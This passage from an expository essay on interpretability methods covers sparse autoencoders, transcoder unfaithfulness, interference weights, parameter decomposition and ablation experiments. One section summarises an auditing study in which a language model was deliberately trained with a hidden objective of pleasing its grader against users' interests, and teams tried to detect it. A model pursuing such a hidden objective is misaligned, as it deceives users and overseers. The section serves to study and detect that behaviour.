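In a further control, each word (strictly, each token) got a new random code every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the good scores came from each word having a fixed code. Even a random network normally receives the same code every time "Tuesday" appears, so a feature can respond reliably to the word before the network has learned anything about days.

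Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained models from random ones, the number of different tokens a feature responds to. In trained models, the features of later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas in random models they still responded to only one or a few. So they claim only that a high average score is poor evidence of learned computation, not that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

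Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar control on trained language models by restricting the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, the autoencoder's feature directions started at random and could turn only slightly during training. Its features were nearly as easy to describe as those of an ordinary autoencoder, with a score of 0.88 versus 0.90. It was also at least as good at targeted edits, such as making a model place Paris in Japan without changing which language the model says Parisians speak.

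However, "slightly" here means up to about 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so a change of 37 degrees allows a lot of learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score dropped from at least 0.72 to between 0.57 and 0.62. The standard tests therefore detect some learning, but not very sensitively.

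Their artificial test is more damaging because they knew the right answer. They invented 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them. Some features occurred far more often than others, as seems to happen in real models. Four autoencoder designs rebuilt the activations with an R² of about 0.71, which looks respectable. But three of the designs recovered at most 9 per cent of the features, the figure reported earlier, and the fourth, called TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

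When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, the TopK autoencoder found 99.9 per cent of them and the other three designs found almost none. In the more realistic version of the task, every design found mainly the most common features. An autoencoder would therefore be likely to miss a feature involved in a rare but dangerous behaviour.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

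Even when an explanation passes every test, a different one may pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. This function takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A person could compute it in several ways, for example:

(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

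The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to check every possible circuit. They removed each combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to label every neuron in a circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activations. Each circuit had 536 consistent sets of labels on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

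They also worked in reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that corresponded to each step. Neurons counted as a match only if they responded to interventions exactly as expected from the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

One neuron can have two different labels that both fit the data. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1. If any sum above 0 counts as "on", the neuron computes "a or b", but if only 2 counts, it computes "a and b". The labels conflict only because the researcher has sorted three values into two categories, and "the neuron counts its active inputs" would describe it better than either. Some of the 45,500 explanations probably arise this way. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards that could rule out some of them, such as requiring an explanation to account for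 every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when one network had to learn several functions at once, although the effect was no longer clear beyond four functions. Large language models do many things with limited space, so they may have fewer explanations per behaviour than these results suggest, but nobody has shown this. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

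Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. If two explanations always lead to the same predictions, either will do. For safety, though, researchers need predictions about untried inputs, where two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree.

### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation a network performs, beyond matching its outputs. It is a particular concern with transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate one layer's computation using a large set of rarely active features. Transcoders make the connections between features easier to read, but these are connections in the transcoder and may differ from how the original network computes.

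Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how an imitation can go wrong. The original network takes a list of numbers and removes any minus signs. It treats each number x separately, using two units:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

A transcoder trained on random lists found this solution easily. Olah then repeated one list, three ones followed by zeros, in the training data. Even when this list made up only 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that recognised the whole list and produced the whole answer. The answer was correct, but the original network processes that list like any other. The transcoder memorised the list because training penalises active features, and one memorised feature incurs a smaller penalty than three ordinary ones.

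The difference appears when the input changes slightly. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.01, the original network changes only the first number of its answer, but the memorised feature responds to the whole list, so it changes all three. The Jacobian is the table of all such responses. When Olah also trained the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian, the memorised feature disappeared, although a few others remained slightly wrong. He describes the work as very preliminary. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be the right goal for real models, because overlapping features blur the Jacobian.

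*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related error in transcoders whose features can write to all later layers. The test network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The researchers set its weights by hand, so they knew that the first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them.

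The transcoder gave the right output for all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. It represented the answer as coming straight from the inputs, as if from a lookup table. This was wrong, because removing the second-layer neuron from the real network destroys the answer. Training encouraged this shortcut because a feature that is already active can write to later layers with little extra penalty. In the language models GPT-2 and Gemma 2, transcoders of this kind also attribute more of the computation to early layers than ordinary transcoders do. The same shortcut could explain this, but nobody knows the true circuits in those models.

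This error could badly mislead a researcher who wants to know whether a model reasons in steps or has memorised its answers. The researcher can detect it by intervening on the intermediate step, but not from the outputs alone.

### Compiled programs and planted objectives

Setting weights by hand is practical only for tiny networks. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) automated the job with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list or counts how often each word occurs, into the weights of a working transformer. Anyone can then apply an interpretability method to the weights and compare the result with the program. However, a compiled network is much tidier than a trained one, because the compiler normally stores each variable separately.

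In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to a real inspection. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score well with the automatic grader used in its training, even if users would not want it. Four teams who did not know this had to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth failed, but it could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data.

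This is probably the best evidence that inspectors can find a problem without knowing in advance what it is. Interpretability's contribution is less clear, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which included documents about the grader's supposed preferences. When Anthropic later gave the same problem to an automated investigator, single runs usually missed the objective.

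### How well the test networks represent trained ones

Biologists have no close equivalent of these tests. Jonas and Kording recommend that neuroscientists test their methods on processors, but a brain differs so much from a chip that a method could fail on one and work on the other. Interpretability researchers can build a test system of the same kind as the one they want to understand, and run the same software on both. They can also correct a method soon after it fails, as Olah did by matching Jacobians. This advantage over biology doesn't depend on whether any current method works well.

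But the test systems are simpler than trained models in ways that could matter. Korznikov and colleagues made their artificial features independent of one another, whereas features in trained models often occur together. They also built in the assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that activations are sums of feature directions. If trained models partly work in some other way, an autoencoder could pass the test perfectly and still describe those models poorly.

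The model with the hidden objective is more realistic, since most of what it knows came from ordinary training. But Marks and colleagues deliberately trained the objective into it, which may leave clearer traces than an objective that develops gradually as a side effect. Or the traces may be fainter, because ordinary training lasts far longer. Nobody can tell which without a well-understood example of a harmful objective that arose naturally.

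Failures on simple test networks are therefore more informative than successes. Without a specific reason, we shouldn't expect a method that misses most features in a simple artificial data set to do better on a messier model, but a method that finds them may still fail there. Researchers could measure how well test results generalise by ranking a dozen methods on compiled networks, on models with planted objectives, and on how well each predicts an ordinary model's behaviour on new inputs. If the rankings largely agreed, researchers could improve their methods on inexpensive test networks and expect the improvements to carry over.

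## Whether exact weights can be read when features overlap

Biologists can name every neuron in the worm C. elegans, but they don't know how strongly one affects another. Neural network researchers know every connection strength exactly, but they still have to find the features because features share neurons (superposition).

Once researchers have the features, they can calculate the direct effect of one on another, called a virtual weight, by multiplying the weight matrices on the path between them. Some virtual weights exist only because features overlap and don't reflect anything useful that the network has learned, so exact weights are a smaller advantage over biology than Olah hoped.

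### Five features in two dimensions

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, show the problem in about the simplest network that has it. The network receives a list of numbers x, one for each feature, squeezes the list into fewer numbers h, and tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Suppose there are five features and h has only two numbers. The matrix W turns five numbers into two, and Wᵀ (the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped) turns the two back into five. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, as in the car unit. The term b shifts the outputs up or down.

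Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so five features have to overlap. Spacing them evenly, 72 degrees apart, spreads the overlap fairly, and Olah and colleagues saw these angles in toy networks that they trained. If each direction has length 1, the virtual weight between two features is the cosine of the angle between them. That gives 1 for a feature and itself, 0.309 for neighbours (72 degrees apart) and −0.809 for features that are not neighbours (144 degrees apart). The full matrix WᵀW has 25 virtual weights:

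| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| To 2 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| To 3 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| To 4 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 |
| To 5 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |

The network's job is to copy its input, so only the five 1s are intended. When feature 1 alone is active, multiplying by this matrix gives 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. ReLU removes the negative numbers, but features 2 and 5 still appear at 0.309 although they are absent. Setting every entry of b to −0.309 removes them too, and the output becomes 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0. (Making the five directions slightly longer would bring 0.691 back up to 1.)

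The network now gives the right answer for any single feature, but the exact record still contains all 20 unintended weights. The weight of −0.809 between features 1 and 3 is only a by-product of the lack of space, though someone reading the record might conclude that feature 1 suppresses feature 3. In InceptionV1, units for dogs facing left and right do suppress each other as part of a real circuit. A reader can't tell from the number alone whether a negative weight belongs to such a circuit or is a by-product.

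The by-products can cause errors when two features are active at once. If features 1 and 3 are both present, the output is 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0, which misses both and wrongly indicates feature 2. This error adds little to the training loss if features 1 and 3 hardly ever occur together, but someone worried about a model's behaviour in unusual situations can't ignore it.

But if neighbours 1 and 2 are both present, each raises the other by 0.309. This cancels b, so the output is exactly 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this constructive interference. When features tend to occur together, a network can place them close together so that the overlap strengthens the right outputs. The paper reports clusters of related features in networks with very little space and in networks whose training penalised large weights.

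A weight of 0.309 can hurt or help the network, depending on which features occur together. To tell which, a researcher has to know the inputs the network receives as well as its weights.

### How researchers look for the parts

In the toy network we know the features because we chose them. In a language model, researchers see only activations, which here would be the two numbers in h. A sparse autoencoder is one way to get from activations back to features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe its two steps and what training minimises:

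f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The encoder turns the activations h into a longer list f, in which σ sets most entries to zero. The decoder then approximates h by adding up one direction for each active entry, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. A higher λ gives fewer active entries and a less accurate copy of h. In the five-feature network, a dictionary with the five true directions needs one active entry whenever one feature is present, while the two original units are usually both active, so the penalty favours the true directions.

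Nobody knows how many features a real model has, so researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues asked whether any size yields "canonical units", a unique, complete list of features that can't be divided further. They compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, by moving entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of the added entries improved the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations, so the smaller dictionary had missed something entirely. Others made it worse because they repeated what the smaller dictionary already contained.

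A larger dictionary is more complete, but its entries often combine simpler features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one entry and the sparsity penalty is smaller. Leask and colleagues found such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the dictionary of the first. An entry for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that the best dictionary size depends on the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

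The features an autoencoder finds may also not be unique. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. On one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B model, autoencoders with about 131,000 dictionary entries shared only 30 per cent of their features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a list of the features the model truly uses.

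A more recent study is less discouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in other runs. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a direction within about 46 degrees of it, which is loose but far closer than chance would produce. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group almost never did. The figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent, because they used a different model and a dictionary eight times as large.

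The unstable features also mattered less. Removing four times as many of them damaged the model's predictions less than removing stable ones. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Together, though, the unstable features of one run covered much the same region of the activation space as those of another, so they were not random. Two people can similarly describe the same sheet of paper with axes at different angles.

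This helps more with learning roughly what a layer represents than with reading weights, because a virtual weight belongs to a particular pair of directions. If "blue" and "square" are merged into "blue square", or if the axes are rotated, the virtual weights change even though the network is the same.

### From features to connections

Sparse autoencoders describe activations at one place, and a layer of neurons between two such places isn't a simple multiplication. Transcoders get round this by replacing the layer. Each transcoder feature has one direction that it reads from the layer's input and another that it writes to the output, so researchers can calculate the connection from feature i to a later feature j:

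virtual weight = (direction i writes) · (direction j reads)

For a given input, feature i's effect is the virtual weight times the feature's activation. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), the main innovation is that the virtual weight doesn't depend on the input, so researchers can study it without running the model.

However, connections that run through attention change with the text, so a fixed number can't capture them. Researchers at Anthropic tried adjusting the virtual weights according to how often two features are active together. *Circuit Insights* objects that the adjusted weights can differ a lot from the originals and depend on which texts the researchers used. But the toy network suggests that some dependence on the data may be unavoidable.

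It's also unclear how much transcoders improve on the neurons they replace. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". But its case study of the word "red" gives the method some support, because features that responded only to "red" appeared to combine a few neurons that each also responded to other things.

### Telling intended weights from interference

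An interference weight is a virtual weight that arises because features share space and either doesn't help the network's performance or harms it. Olah and colleagues tried several ways of recognising such weights in toy networks whose intended computation they knew. They describe the results as very preliminary and ask readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

In one experiment, two copies of a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions were trained from different random starts. The intended weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing separately trained networks can therefore help identify interference, much as comparing several worms can show which contacts between neurons are accidental.

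In that experiment the intended weights were also mostly larger, so a researcher could have discarded the small ones. Olah and colleagues then built a harder case, a network with 128 features in 16 dimensions that imitated a more complicated computation, y = ReLU(Ax + v), in which they chose every entry of A. Many of its interference weights were as large as the intended ones, as they also seem to be in real language models.

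Researchers can judge a virtual weight in at least two ways. They can compare it with the ideal weight the network would have if it had space for every feature, or they can remove it and see whether the network's errors grow. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used the harder toy network to test methods that rank virtual weights by importance. A method trained for the purpose was best at choosing which weights to keep so that errors stayed low, but a different method was best at recovering the known entries of A, so the two criteria don't always select the same weights.

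Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that researchers who care about a model's goals can ignore interference weights, since these are essentially noise. But they say the claim needs serious scrutiny because much may depend on it. Interference may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. This could happen in the toy network, where anyone who knew the weights could make it report feature 2 by presenting features 1 and 3.

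### A tiny model with 331 million virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same problem in a model trained on ordinary text and computer code. The model has one layer, 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to stand in for its neurons, then calculated all of the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and predictions, about 331 million in total.

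The number grows because virtual weights connect every input to every output. On the direct path from input token to prediction, the model maps 4,096 possible tokens to 256 dimensions and back, which takes about 2.1 million stored weights. The same path has 16.8 million virtual weights, one for each of the 4,096 × 4,096 pairs of input and output tokens. The paths through attention have many more.

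In one example, the training text contains the word ACETYLCHOLINE, and the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". Yet on the direct path, the largest virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has any effect during training, it makes the prediction worse. The model still predicts "E" because other paths outweigh this weight's effect.

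Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that acts directly on the score of one output token, they estimate it as:

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [s² × p × (1 − p)]

Here s is the activation at the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives to the output token. If w and s are both 1, a weight towards a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.125, but one towards a token with a probability of 0.001 scores only about 0.0005. A large weight can therefore be almost irrelevant. For example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

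Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when the weight is removed:

helpfulness = average of (loss without the weight − loss with it)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. A weight's score is positive if the weight helps and negative if it hurts. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so Turner and colleagues needed up to a billion tokens of text to measure the average for each weight. This took too much compute to do for more than a sample of the weights.

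Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size gives a much more sensible list, with "T" first, "E" second, and "utions" far down. Reranking makes little difference for a feature that responds to Chinese text, because its largest weights are already helpful. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights point to pieces of Arabic script. Reranking moves these down but leaves some harmful weights near the top.

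Exact weights can also mislead a researcher who looks at only one path into a feature. One feature for line breaks in computer code had its largest positive weights from positions in the text, which suggested that it depended on where a token stands. But position also reached the feature through attention, with nearly the opposite effect, so the two almost cancelled out. The important weights were negative and stopped the feature from responding to other kinds of blank space.

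### How many weights are left

Many of the 331 million virtual weights can be removed with little effect on the loss. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70 per cent, the loss rose by about 0.01 nats (natural-log units), which means the model gave the right token about 1 per cent less probability on average. Removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07 nats. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, and in each group the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight.

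In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent appeared to help. Even after excluding those whose effect could be zero, the share was in the tens of per cent, which still leaves tens of millions of helpful weights in the whole translated model. The original model has only 2.9 million weights in total, so translating it into meaningful parts made the description longer.

The helpfulness is unevenly spread, with a long tail like the one geneticists found for height. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43 per cent of the virtual weights account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, but reaching 99 per cent takes 13.6 per cent of them. In this model, that means about 8 million weights for the first 90 per cent and another 37 million for the next 9. These figures are rough because they come from adding up the effects of single weights, and removing many at once can have a different effect.

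This is the best support so far for the view that exact weights aren't an explanation, since a one-layer model is about as simple as a language model gets. But the evidence comes from only one model, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights, although in the toy networks interference remained after full training.

Turner and colleagues suspect that better ways of scoring weights won't help much, and that the problem is the basis, the set of parts whose connections they measured. The same network can have many connections in one basis and few in another. Suppose 2,000 tokens end words, 2,000 others begin words, and every token in the first group makes every token in the second more likely. Connecting the tokens directly takes 4 million weights. Adding one part that means "a word has just ended" reduces this to 4,000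 weights, with 2,000 going into that part and 2,000 coming out.

The reply is reasonable because language is full of such groupings and individual tokens describe it crudely. But nobody has yet found a basis in which this model becomes simple. Some researchers avoid the problem by training models with few weights from the start, and others trace which features matter on one prompt at a time.

### Dividing up the weights instead

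Another response is to look for parts in the weights instead of the activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, it's natural to search for them there. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced this approach, called parameter decomposition. It splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

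In the five-feature network, W can be split into five components, one for each feature. When only feature 1 is active, removing any combination of the other four components leaves the output unchanged. The 20 unintended weights therefore need no separate components. Apollo Research reports that the first version of the method largely found such components in a toy network with superposition, but needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less computation and is less sensitive to its settings.

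Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in its input (v) and writes one direction to its output (u). There can be more pieces than dimensions, as superposition requires. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs at each point in a text. Training checks these estimates by removing the supposedly unnecessary pieces in many combinations, including the combinations most likely to cause damage.

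Removing all the pieces at once would be too weak a test of whether each one is necessary. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both would seem unnecessary, although removing either one alone changes it.

The method produced about 10,000 pieces that were in use, and the model needed 205 of them at a typical point in a text. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (by a somewhat stricter count), while transcoders used nearly every feature they were allowed. This suggests that the number of pieces reflects the model rather than the researcher's choice of dictionary size, but it doesn't by itself show that separate runs find the same pieces.

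The pieces do not yet fully account for the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that the method marked as needed, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. A long enough search also found combinations of removals that broke the model completely, though the researchers argue that a correct decomposition need not survive every such search.

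Bushnaq and colleagues' analysis of the sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows how a short explanation can mislead. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and they found six pieces of the model that raised this to 0.895 on their own. Some of the six carry the information that a princess is female, and others make a pronoun likely after "lost". But when a search chose which of the other pieces to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005, so those pieces can't have been irrelevant. With an explanation that used 150 pieces, the probability under this kind of search was 0.443.

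The method's basic assumption, that mechanisms add up in the weights, is also in doubt. Olah and colleagues give a counterexample in which a network has to double two features that share one dimension, one as positive numbers and the other as negative. A single weight of 2 doubles both, so there are not two components to add. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* treats the assumption as an open empirical question for larger networks. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

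The approach does not remove interference either. Turner and colleagues point out that the virtual weights between components will show similar interference. In the five-feature network, the components for features 1 and 3 still overlap by −0.809.

### What would settle it

A fair test of whether parameter decomposition separates intended connections from interference needs a network in which researchers know both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has yet run this test. The harder toy network would be a good place to start, because its designers chose the matrix A. The method would be a serious candidate for larger models if it recovered A's entries without the interference, but there would be little reason to trust it on millions of features if it failed on only 128.

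The claim about a better basis can be tested on the one-layer model. It currently takes about 45 million virtual weights to account for 99 per cent of the helpfulness. A basis that needed fewer than the model's own 2.9 million weights would show that the translation can make a network simpler, and one that needed a few thousand would let a person read the whole model. If several groups tried very different bases and all still needed tens of millions of virtual weights, the pessimists would have a much stronger case, at least for this model.

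Researchers also need to know whether they can ignore interference on the inputs that matter for safety. They could test this by removing all the weights that seem useless or harmful on ordinary text, then comparing the reduced model with the original on rare combinations of features and on inputs designed to cause errors. If the two behaved alike, researchers could safely use the shorter description that leaves those weights out. Otherwise, that description would only describe what training rewarded, and researchers would still need the removed weights to predict what the model does.

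## What cheap interventions and retraining add

Interpretability researchers can change parts of a neural network far more easily and precisely than biologists can change parts of an organism. They can also retrain a whole network to make it easier to understand, which has hardly any precedent in biology.

### How a network experiment compares with a biological one

Randi and colleagues needed 113 worms to measure about 23,000 pairs of neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each of 331 million virtual weights affects the model's predictions, averaged over about 537 million tokens of text.

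Network experiments are also more precise than biological ones. Zebrafish biologists can disable a gene by editing the DNA (a knockout) or temporarily block its effect by injecting a molecule called a morpholino (a knockdown), but morpholinos can disturb other genes as well. A network researcher changes only the values they meant to change, although changing one unit may still affect several features if they share it.

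A network also gives the same result every time, whereas in zebrafish the outcome can depend on the animal's age and genetic background, according to *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*.

The biggest difference is how many combinations researchers can try. The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried 5,000 random sets of three just to find good controls for one experiment. But the heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of all sizes, so researchers can still test only a tiny fraction and need some idea of where to look.

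### Three ways to intervene on one circuit

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe a circuit simple enough to show how the main interventions work. Their model, trained at OpenAI on Python code, must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron, the detector, is active at any opening mark. Another, the classifier, is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the classifier's value from there. A positive value makes the model choose a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

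Suppose, for simplicity, that the classifier outputs +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. The researcher first runs the model normally on text that opens with a double mark. The head copies the +1, and the model correctly closes the text with a double mark.

Ablation means removing a part, usually by fixing its activation at 0 or at its average. The researcher runs the same text again with the classifier fixed at 0. The head now copies 0, so the model no longer has the information about which mark to use. This shows that the circuit depends on the classifier, but it doesn't show what the classifier's values mean.

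The researcher can find that out by setting the activation by hand. Fixing the classifier at −1 makes the model close the text with a single quotation mark, even though the text opened with a double one.

The researcher can also copy an activation from one run into another. They run the model on the same text with a single opening mark, save the classifier's value, and paste it into the run with the double mark. The result is the same, but the researcher doesn't have to guess a suitable value, and the model produces the pasted value naturally.

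Swapping values between two runs can miss essential parts. The detector has the same value in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing, even though the head can't find the opening mark without it. Gao and colleagues saw this problem in early experiments and chose ablation instead.

### When other parts compensate

Ablation can also miss essential parts, because later layers may compensate for what was removed. GPT-2 small can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the right name, but when researchers remove all three, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" falls only about 11 per cent, from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues attribute the small drop to eight backup heads. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all these heads' separate effects.

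McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion weights that was trained without dropout, a method that switches units off at random during training and so encourages backups to form. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

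Organisms also compensate. In *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis*, zebrafish injected with a morpholino to knock down the gene *tmem33* developed abnormal blood vessels, but fish with the gene knocked out developed normally and survived to adulthood. To test whether the morpholino's side effects caused the difference, the researchers injected it into the knockout fish too. Certain arteries grew significantly longer in these fish than in injected fish with a working copy of the gene. Side effects alone should have harmed both groups equally, so the knockout fish had probably compensated for the missing gene.

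Biologists first reported compensation for a deleted gene in 1969, in yeast. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) still described understanding of the mechanisms as limited. Biologists have since studied one mechanism in which a cell breaks down the faulty messages copied from a damaged gene, and this breakdown causes the cell to use related genes more.

A fish that compensates in this way changes which genes it uses, whereas an ablation leaves a language model's weights unchanged and alters only the inputs to later parts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the apparent repair is something those parts were already doing. The study examined how four language models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict.

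Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues changed them gradually. They call the size of the change a dose, λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite kind of statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. (In the example with quotation marks, the dose is simply the classifier's value.) They then measured how much a later part contributed to the right verdict, and found that the contribution was roughly a straight line:

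contribution = own + γ × λ

Suppose a later part has own = 1 and γ = −3. In the normal model its contribution is 1 − 3 = −2, so it works against the right verdict. When the core neuron's signal disappears (λ = 0), the contribution rises to 1. The part follows the same rule in both states, but a researcher who tested only those two would think a backup had switched on.

Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted two other doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 parts because they write words related to truth or falsehood, so the proportions may differ for other parts. On the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

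Whichever account is right, network researchers can measure compensation and correct for it. Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads, then measured how much more each of the other 141 heads mattered than before. Ranked by this increase, a randomly chosen backup head came above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that tested only the intact model. They also removed the main heads while holding the heads they had found at their original activations. The model's preference for the right name then fell sharply, which confirmed that those heads had been compensating. Biologists usually can't keep the rest of an animal from changing when they remove a part.

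### States the network never enters by itself

An intervention can also mislead by pushing a network into a state that no real input produces. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. The neutral value is 4, so setting the neuron to zero is not a neutral way to remove it. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, zero is a dose of −4, far outside the natural range of −1 to 1. The straight-line rule also breaks down outside this range, so we may learn little about the normal model from results obtained there.

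Swapping in values from real inputs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because values that each occur naturally may never occur together. In the circuit for quotation marks, for example, a researcher could give the classifier a strong value at a place where the detector is inactive.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ablation can create unnatural states, but they argue that such states should harm a model's performance much more often than they help it. They conclude that a circuit that still works after everything else is ablated is probably real. This argument matters a great deal for their main experiment, in which they retrained models to be readable.

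### Training a model to have few connections

Biologists can breed animals and edit their genes, but they can't produce a worm that behaves normally with a thousandth of the usual connections. Gao and colleagues did something similar with language models. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

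To find circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when every other part was fixed at its average activation. At the same level of task performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task.

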